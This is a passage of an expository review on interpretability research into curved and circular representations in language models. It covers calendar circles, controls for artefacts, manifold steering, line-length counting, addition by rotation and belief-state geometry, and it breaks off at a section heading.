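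Neuroscientists have a similar problem with waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, comment on work by Shinn, who showed that data without any oscillation can have components that oscillate. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a short derivation of one such case. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ for neuron $i$, but each response is shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

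$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

The responses would all lie along one direction without the shifts. The shifts add a second component that follows the slope $z'(t)$, which is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls. This component looks like a wave, although no neuron oscillates. Plotting the signal against its slope gives a closed loop.

Even so, the weekday circle reflects real structure, because PCA is very unlikely to put randomly placed points in calendar order. Ignoring the starting point and direction of travel, seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders and twelve months in about 20 million. The months also form a closed loop rather than an open arch, which means that December and January have similar vectors. But the roundness of the loop is weak evidence of anything further. The derivation of the month circle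 from word statistics uses the same mathematics as these artefacts, and it applies equally to one circular feature and to twelve separate features whose directions overlap with their neighbours'.

### What random data can reproduce

One way to check an analysis is to repeat it on data that should not contain the pattern. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues did this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* for a 2025 paper by Park and colleagues on categories and hierarchies. Park and colleagues had found that categorical concepts form polytopes, solids with flat faces, in the model's representation space, and that the vectors for broader and narrower concepts are at right angles in a particular way. Golechha and colleagues got the same polytopes from random concepts. They also found the right angles between random concepts and between concepts with opposite meanings.

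Critics attribute the polytopes to whitening, a preprocessing step that rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. Before whitening, a few directions may hold much of the variation, and many vectors resemble each other because they share those directions. After whitening, no direction dominates, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. A few nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length automatically form the corners of a regular polytope.

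This undermines the published geometric evidence for categories and hierarchies, but not the evidence for the circles, because the circles did not depend on whitening and random words would not be arranged in calendar order. It still shows why a claim about curves needs the same kind of control.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) compares how well a hypothesized shape fits a model's activations when the labels are correct and when they are shuffled. To test whether dates lie on a circle, the method calculates how far apart any two dates would be on a circle, then finds the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces those distances. The score measures the fit on held-out examples, and higher is better. For dates, the circle scored 1.93 with correct labels and 1.00 with shuffled ones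 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 2.93 and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-3B. For times of day, shuffling lowered the score much less, from 1.21 to 0.99 in the Llama model and from 1.04 to 0.98 in the Qwen model. There is therefore good evidence for a circle of dates in these models, but not much for a circle of times.

It is harder to establish the exact shape of a representation than to show that it has some order. When Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times, a circle scored 2.27 for dates in Llama-3.2-3B, a semicircle 2.15 and a straight line 1.85. The differences are statistically significant, but the semicircle, which would put December at the opposite end from January, fits almost as well as the circle. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid arrangements of the same concept at once.

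They also mention that the prompts may have produced one of the findings. Durations between one day and four years fitted a logarithmic scale best, which resembles how people perceive many quantities. But the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, so the compression could come from the dataset.

### Which distances mean anything

Doubling one axis of a layer's activation space and halving every weight that reads from it changes many distances and angles between activation vectors but leaves the network's outputs the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about a representation depends on whether such a change counts as a new representation or as the old one in different coordinates. Researchers rarely say which they mean, so the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ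 in which representations count as the same.

Yao and colleagues express this with a group $G$, the set of changes that count as mere redescription. A procedure $F$ extracts some object from a representation $\phi$, such as a direction or a subspace, and the claim is a statement $P$ about that object. For every change $g$ in the group, two conditions must hold:

$$F(g\cdot\phi) = g\cdot F(\phi), \qquad P(g\cdot m) = P(m)$$

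The first condition is that changing the coordinates and then extracting the object gives the same result as extracting the object and then changing its coordinates. The second is that the change does not affect whether the claim is true of an object $m$. A larger group of coordinate changes makes the claim stronger, but fewer properties stay the same under every change in it.

| Changes that count as redescription | Properties that survive |
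|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Number of dimensions, which subspaces contain or cross each other |
| Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | The same, plus angles, cosine similarity and nearest neighbours |
| Rotation or reflection and a shift | The same, plus lengths, distances and reconstruction error |

If we stretch the vertical axis of the weekday circle by a factor of three, the circle becomes an ellipse. Monday is then 2.38 from Tuesday, and Tuesday is 1.02 from Wednesday, although both distances were 0.87 before. The days still need two dimensions and form a closed loop in the same order. Yao and colleagues do not list curvature among the properties that a stretch can alter, but it belongs there, since an ellipse bends more sharply at its ends than at its sides. "The weekdays lie on a closed loop in a plane" is therefore a much safer claim than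 "the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle". Modell and colleagues' finding that length along a curve of dates is proportional to the number of days also depends on ruling out uneven stretching of the axes.

Whitening is also a stretch of this kind, which is how it could create right angles. For Yao and colleagues, the dispute over Park and colleagues' results is therefore about which way of measuring angles is right.

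Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's architecture whether it uses a geometric property. An attention layer compares tokens by taking dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Applying any invertible linear map to the queries and the matching inverse map to the keys leaves all these dot products unchanged. The angles between keys can change, however, so they are not determined by what a standard attention layer computes. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens whose keys point in similar directions. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs. Transforming the queries and keys in this way does not affect the residual stream, where researchers found most of the circles, so this argument does not rule out claims about angles there.

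Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network's distances are facts about that network, even if other networks could compute the same function with different distances. But they argue that a researcher who wants to say anything more general has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs. Tiblias and colleagues found that the same kind of shape usually fitted best in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. That supports general claims about shapes, though not about exact distances.

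### Noise in a small subspace

Causal interventions partly avoid the problem of coordinates, because a model's output doesn't depend on the coordinates researchers use to describe its activations. Tiblias and colleagues used prompts about three people who did the same thing, such as taking a bus, on different dates. The model had to complete a sentence like "The first person that took a bus was". In Llama-3.2-3B, they added random noise to the first layer at the last token of each date and measured how often the model still gave the right name.

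Accuracy fell steadily as noise inside the fitted subspace became stronger, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect on accuracy. Noise spread over the whole vector did far more damage at low strengths. The test used the three tasks on which models had done best to begin with, so that any drop would be easy to see.

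The result shows that the model depends on information in a very small part of its activation space, and that the method found this part. But a random subspace is a weak control, because the layer has about 3,000 dimensions and two random directions are unlikely to contain much that the model depends on for any task. A stronger control would have been a subspace that varies as much but represents something else, such as the person's name.

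More importantly, adding noise cannot show what shape the representation has. If the dates were separate features whose directions happened to lie in the same small subspace, the noise would hide them just as well. The test shows that the subspace matters, which is also what Engels and colleagues' weekday interventions showed most clearly.

A lack of damage is also hard to interpret. Prompts about times of day were the least affected, even when noise was added to the whole vector. Tiblias and colleagues think this is because the noise was applied only to the minutes in expressions such as "19:37". The hour was usually enough to find the answer, and it was still available from an earlier token. Noise in later layers also had less effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

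Two further findings suggest that the models use these shapes, though neither settles it. First, the shape at the end of the prompt depends on the question. The dates formed a circle when the question was who did something first, and separate clusters for the seasons when it was who did it in spring. If the curve came only from similarities between dates, the question should make little difference, although the researchers did use different labels for the two tasks. Second, better-formed shapes went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51). This held only for the three Llama models, which did better than guessing, and an easier task might well improve both the shape and the accuracy.

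### Steering a simulated car

Testing whether the model uses the curve's shape requires moving an activation vector along the curve and comparing the result with that of moving it off the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe such a test, done at Goodfire, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They first fitted curves to activations from ordinary runs. They then compared moving along a curve, which they call manifold steering, with linear steering, which moves in a straight line between the same two points.

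Mountain car is the easiest case to picture. In this standard simulation, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and an action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing). An encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for 100 drives, averaged them for each position of the car, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve bends back on itself, so the far left of the track and the goal on the right are close together in activation space.

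They then moved the encoder's output from one position to another in 20 steps. When they followed the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they followed the straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire describes the regions between stretches of the curve as "voids" that the model cannot handle. It also says that some straight paths cross another part of the curve, which makes the car jump to the position represented there.

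The numbers for this model are less informative than the pictures. Distance along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along a second curve, which was meant to represent the model's behaviour. Straight-line distance had a correlation of only 0.06. But Wurgaft and colleagues did not calculate "behaviour" from the predicted frames. They gave each position $b$ a probability according to how close the encoder's output $v$ was to $\mu_b$, the point for that position on the activation curve:

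$$p_b \propto \exp\!\left(-\lVert v-\mu_b\rVert / 0.5\right)$$

The second curve is therefore calculated from the first, so it would be surprising if they disagreed. The same problem affects a test in the opposite direction. The researchers started with straight lines between 30 pairs of positions and adjusted the activations to produce the desired sequence of position probabilities. The average distance from the activation curve fell from 2.22 to 0.29. Since the probabilities depend on closeness to points on that curve, the adjustment was very likely to move the activations toward it. The predicted frames avoid this problem because the decoder is a separate part of the network.

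### Steering between days, letters and ages

The language-model experiments measure behaviour properly, using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gives to possible answers. Wurgaft and colleagues used addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activation vectors for each correct answer, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions, and fitted a curve through them. They fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities. For weekdays, the second curve is also a loop, because the model puts most of its probability on one day and much of the rest on that day's neighbours.

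For each pair of answers, they replaced the activation at the last token with 50 points in turn, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. They scored each path by how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. At each of the 50 points, this distance is

$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

where $p$ is the model's output distribution and $q$ is the nearest distribution on the output curve. The distance is zero if the two are identical. The table adds it up over the whole path, so lower is better. The correlations compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve.

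| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight path as on the curved one. In the weekday experiment, moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight path, the answer tended to jump between days that were not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that on this path the model also gave probability to words that are not days.

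The effect is larger for ages than for weekdays. Averaged over 50 points, the weekday scores correspond to an overlap with ordinary outputs of about 98% along the straight path and 99% along the curve. For ages, the figures are 76% and 90%. The straight path between weekdays produces very unusual outputs only in places, while the one between ages produces unusual outputs much of the time.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the correct order and drew both curves through the points in that order. Any such curve gets longer with every point, so if two curves have fairly even steps, their lengths up to each point will be highly correlated even if the points are in random places. The 0.999 correlation might hold up under a test like the one Golechha and colleagues applied to polytopes, but Wurgaft and colleagues do not report a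 test with random points.

The steering result also follows partly from the design. The activation curve passes through the average vector for Tuesday, so the model would be expected to answer "Tuesday" there. A straight line from Monday to Thursday does not pass through that point. If each weekday had its own direction, a straight path would also be expected to reduce the Monday component and increase the Thursday component without passing through Tuesday. The experiment therefore counts against the days lying in order on a single straight scale, but not against their having seven separate directions.

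A better test of smoothness would compare the curve with straight segments joining the same averages, or with a path that visits them in a scrambled order. Even this would be difficult for weekdays, because a straight segment between neighbouring days on a circle stays within a tenth of the radius from the circle. Ages or dates have many values between any two distant ones, so there would be more room to fit the curve through some values and test it at others.

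The comparison between the two kinds of steering is also unfair, because moving along the curve changed only the 64 fitted dimensions of the prompt's activation vector, while linear steering replaced the entire vector with an average over many prompts. Some of linear steering's odd outputs could come from losing information about the prompt rather than from following a straight path.

The reverse test avoids this difference and is probably the best evidence that the curve's location matters. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, then searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search began from a straight line and could move in 32 dimensions, many more than the seven weekdays require, so it could have ended in many places, but it ended fairly close to the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means exactly on the curve, the paths it found scored 0.77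 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For every task except weekdays, however, the researchers added a small penalty to stop the search from reaching the outputs with unusually long vectors. This suggests that the model usually follows the curve, but that activations away from it can produce the same outputs.

In another experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the 25 points of a grid and gave the model a 2,048-word sequence in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. The activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted position in that direction and left its position in the other direction nearly unchanged. Along straight paths, the predicted position again jumped. The researchers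 had to use the known grid to fit the sheet, but the model must have derived the layout from the prompt, since ordinary text does not arrange these words in a grid.

Wurgaft and colleagues also see their approach as a partial answer to the problem that an unrestricted map can find any algorithm in any network. They fit the curve to ordinary activations before intervening, so the interventions can fail. This restricts the method, but it does not show what the model does with the curve. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where the answer is already present and similar activations will naturally produce similar outputs. As they acknowledge, all their experiments change the model's answer directly, and none changes an intermediate quantity that the model needs to compute something else. One such quantity is the number of characters in a line of text, which a model can use to decide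 where to break the line.

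## What models compute with curved representations

Researchers have traced two intermediate quantities in the most detail, the length of a line of text and the sum of two numbers, following each from the parts of a model that produce it to the parts that read it. A third body of work concerns probabilities, which are relevant here because a system that searches also has to keep track of several possibilities at once.

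### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. The model receives only tokens, without their character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, does this. It has to count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

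Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. The researchers then averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variation among them.

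Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features along the curve. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger. Usually two features are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features. They treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of one object, though they think the curve gives a much simpler account of the computation.

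As with the calendar circles, the interventions matter more than the plot. Deleting the six dimensions in one early layer raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line so far had 42 characters, and the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

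### Why one dimension would not do

A linear probe can predict the count very well ($R^2$ of 0.985), but this does not show that the model stores the count on a straight scale, because a curve can also move steadily in one direction while it bends in others. A straight scale would serve the model badly for two reasons.

One advantage of a curve over a ray is resolution, the ability to distinguish nearby values. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray from zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale activation vectors to a standard length before most layers use them, which removes much of the difference between two points on the same ray. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths but point in different directions.

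The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. It does this in attention layers, each of which contains several heads. A head scores each earlier token by the dot product of a query and a key, and copies information from the tokens with the highest scores. If the count and the width were represented as single numbers, this score would be their product. A count of 45 would score 2,250 in a line of width 50 and 4,500 in a line of width 100, so the score would be higher for the line with more room left.

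Now suppose that counts and widths both lie on a circle, at 2.4 degrees per character. A head can rotate the counts by 12 degrees, or five characters, before taking the dot product. A count of 45 then points in the same direction as a width of 50, so their dot product is 1, while its dot product with a width of 100 is $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$. The same rotation works for every width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this with the real curves. The model stores the line width at the line breaks, on a separate curve. A "boundary head" twists one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head from the same layer did not align the two curves this way.

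### Why the curve ripples

A flat circle would still separate counts too weakly for this purpose. At 2.4 degrees per character, the score falls only from 1 to 0.91 ten characters away from the best match. The model needs similar vectors for nearby counts and clearly different vectors for more distant ones. That would be easy with 150 dimensions, but with six the curve has to bend repeatedly to keep its distant parts apart, and these bends are the ripples.

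Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with 150 points around a loop, where each point resembles only its close neighbours. The mathematics is that of the circle of months. The table of similarities breaks down into waves, and the best five-dimensional version keeps a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If these are equally strong, two points separated by an angle $\theta$ around the loop have a cosine similarity of

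$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

The similarity is 1 between a point and itself and falls to 0 between points 30 places apart. It reaches −0.25 at 45 places, returns to 0 at 60 and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the loop. A few slow waves cannot add up to a single narrow peak, so the similarity drops below 0 and rises again. The similarities between character-count vectors in Haiku also go from positive to negative and back to positive.

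Another advantage of a curve made of waves is that a linear map can slide it along itself. To move every point forward by the same amount, the map rotates the plane of the slowest wave by some angle, the plane of the next wave by twice that angle, and so on. The boundary heads depend on this sliding, which an arbitrary wiggly curve would not allow. The curve in Haiku only approximately has this form, since its counts are less finely spaced further along the line. Pure waves explain up to ten percentage points less of its variation than the same number of principal components.

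Karkada and colleagues derived ripples from word statistics, and Modell and colleagues suggested that ripples might help later layers. The character-count curve in Haiku adds to both accounts. A theory with one fixed vector per word does not directly explain this curve, because a character count is not a word, and identifiable heads in Haiku use the curve's shape.

### Several heads, one curve

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous; one head, for example, responds almost identically when 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. The first head's output varies most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, the second's when 10–20 remain, and the third's when 5–15 remain. Each output lies nearly along a straight line, but their sum is a curve with evenly spaced points, and two dimensions contain 92% of its variation. After finding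 the first such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others.

Haiku builds the original character count in a similar way. In the first layer, a head acts as a coarse switch by attending to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreading its attention over the most recent ones. One head, for example, attends to the line break for about four tokens, or 16 characters at roughly four characters per token. The head then corrects its estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Five such heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head again writes along something close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together.

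The final decision about whether the next word fits on the line can be made with a flat boundary rather than a curve. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If $r$ characters remain and the next word has $w$, a direction that points along the first quantity and against the second gives $r - w$, and the word fits if this is not negative. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary in three dimensions on real text. Given one place where a line break belongs and one where it does not, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some of the errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

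The most convincing test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In records of code changes, a new count might sensibly begin after the marker "@@", and some of the counting heads also respond to it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction badly were mainly other code symbols. The more a string drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, the more it tended to change the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

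Similar curves occur in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and fitted linear probes for the character count. The best probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. GPT-2 models predicted at most 20% of the line breaks, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B. The small Pythia-410m predicted 64%, so size alone does not explain the difference.

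These results are correlational, and the shape of the curves is weak evidence by itself because principal component analysis of a long random walk also produces an arch, which turns about 230 degrees around its centre. T-Tech measured a turn of roughly 260 to 290 degrees over a full line in the two main components. Nobody has yet traced the boundary heads in these models as Gurnee and colleagues did in Haiku.

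### Addition as rotation

The best-known computation on circles comes from a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network saw 30% of all possible pairs and learned to answer the rest. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $360/113$ degrees, and then adds angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

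$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

The network uses five circles with different values of $w$, because a single circle would score some wrong answers almost as high as the correct one. On one of the five, an answer that is wrong by eight lies only 3.2 degrees from the correct answer and scores 0.998 instead of 1. Its average score over all five circles, weighted equally, is 0.28.

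Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Keeping only the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines halved the network's already tiny loss. Removing those ten directions made the network worse than random guessing. This network therefore relies on the circles to compute its answers, but the task is itself circular and the network had nothing else to learn.

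Large language models also use circles for ordinary addition, even though it does not wrap around. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models that add numbers below 100. They describe each number's vector as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share one point, so the position gives the last digit.

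Researchers tested this by replacing a number's activation vector in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, with the nearest point on the fitted helix. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 logits. Restoring the whole vector raised it by 8.3, using as many principal components as the helix has dimensions raised it by 6.1, and using a polynomial fit raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the curve's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

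In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities above, and mention that small networks sometimes learn a different method for the same task. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

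### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues looked at that step in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. The addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, on circles that fit the decimal system rather than the calendar. For "six months after August", the model adds 8 and 6 there, and later layers convert the sum to a month. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the addition as several small problems solved in parallel:

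| Period of the circle | Angle of 8 | Angle of 6 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | The sum is 4 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 504°, the same as 144° | The sum ends in 4 |

For the circle of period 5, the identity for the cosine gives

$$\cos 288^\circ = (-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(0.95) = 0.31$$

The identity for the sine gives −0.95, and the sine and cosine together determine the point for 4. These three circles cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the model must also use longer periods. On a circle of period 20, the angles are 144 and 108 degrees, which add up to 252 degrees, the angle for 14.

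The identities require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Neurons in Llama can do this because each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the results. In questions about the calendar or the clock, about 17 of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified use one weighted sum for each number. In one of these neurons, the first sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each neuron adds a vector in the plane of a circle, and the direction of the combined vector gives the answer, which no neuron computes alone.

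These 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. Researchers also copied the part of the activation vector that holds the answer from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, the copied activations produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

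Copying activations shows that a sum is present at layer 18, but doesn't show what shape it has. To test the circles, Feucht and colleagues found them in plain addition problems, then rotated them during questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as predicted, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. They conclude that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation, and Goodfire calls the evidence "compelling, but incomplete". The model might also hold the sum in another form, or the fitted circles might be slightly wrong.

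The model does not seem to use the calendar circle to do the addition. The circle is present throughout the model at the word "August", but probes could not reliably detect a circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already added the numbers.

The same experiments show that a network can have easily interpreted neurons and still compute on circles, so a high share of such neurons is not evidence against curved representations. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, a single circle explains at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. The 28 neurons in Llama also fall into separate groups, one for each period. One neuron responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. An inspector could correctly label it "odd sum", and Cammarata's audit would presumably count it as having one function. When the researchers removed this neuron and its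 counterpart for even sums, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it.

### Keeping track of probabilities

Counts and sums have one correct value, but a model often has to predict text without knowing which of several situations it is in. The theory of optimal prediction describes this with a hidden Markov model, a process with a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, both with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens. The belief state is the list of probabilities that the observer should give to the hidden states. After a token $x$, the belief $\eta$ becomes

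$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from the first state to the second. Dividing by the sum of the entries makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A simple process emits 0, then 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token they see is 1. The second position always emits 1, and the random position emits it half the time, so the next token is the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is 0, those two possibilities become equally likely, and the process is now about to emit either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The observer therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability, as they did before seeing any tokens, but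 their beliefs about the process's position have changed. If another 0 appears, an observer who remembers the earlier "1, 0" knows that a 1 comes next, while an observer who has seen only the last 0 gives 1 a probability of 2/3.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on processes with hidden states. When there are three hidden states, a belief about which one the process is in is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For one process, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, and a linear map from the residual stream to the triangle recovered it. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the same method put every point near the centre. In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's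 representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between predictions (0.31). For this process, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

These representations are multi-dimensional but not curved, because the triangle is flat. A probe can read each probability along a fixed direction, although the probabilities depend on each other because they must sum to 1.

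Shai and colleagues did not test how the transformer updates its beliefs. The formula goes through the tokens one at a time, but a transformer processes them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* and found that attention adds up one arrow for each earlier token. Each arrow points towards a corner of the triangle, and its weight shrinks with the token's distance. In one example, each step back reduces the weight to 55% of its previous value. This treats the tokens as independent pieces of evidence, which is only approximately right. The MLP then moves the result close to the correct belief.

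Large language models also represent belief states for processes they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Interventions on the probed subspace that substituted an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, while interventions that kept the correct belief left the predictions about as good as before.

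This is good evidence that the models use information in that subspace, but it is less clear that they represent exactly these beliefs. Probes for the beliefs of one process also worked on activations from a different process, and they worked better than the similarity of the two processes would explain. Balcells and colleagues infer that some of the information in the activations is not specific to the process. A detailed record of recent letters might produce part of the effect.

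Natural text is harder to test because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore uses generated text with a known hidden variable. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while the variable, which had eight states, steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token the variable usually kept its state and occasionally moved to a neighbouring one on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew everything about the process.

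The eight states also formed a ring in the transformer's activations, but Jerpelea recognised that this first result was misleading. Just after a change of state, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging the activations would produce a ring anyway. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the main components, but a weaker one remained in other dimensions and explained 38% of the variation among the states. The correct order fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives, whereas its fit was unremarkable in two control models. This suggests that a concept can get its shape from how its values follow each other in text.

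### A value for every place

A belief state assigns a probability to every hidden state. A planner needs something similar, a value function, which assigns a number to every possible situation according to how good it is. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call both of them feature fields, meaning features that are whole functions over some space rather than single numbers. Their method for finding them is the linear field probe. It gives every point $s$ of the space its own reading direction $\varphi(s)$, so that one activation vector $x$ contains the entire function:

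$$f(s) = \varphi(s)\cdot x$$

Suppose the space is a ring and the reading directions form a flat circle. The activation vector $(2, 0)$ then gives 2 at the starting point, 0 a quarter of the way round and −2 on the opposite side. Every other vector in that plane also gives one peak and one low point. To store a function with two separate peaks, the reading directions have to bend through more dimensions, as the curve of character counts does. Yocum and colleagues prove more generally that the geometry of the reading directions determines exactly which functions a linear reading can recover. They also report evidence that transformers learn such fields.

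*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applied the method to a language model's estimate of the average of a series of random numbers. Probes for averages between 300 and 700 formed one coherent family rather than unrelated classifiers. This family represents a belief about the average. A network can also have a value function without searching, because it could learn during training which situations are good and move towards them.

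### What a search would need

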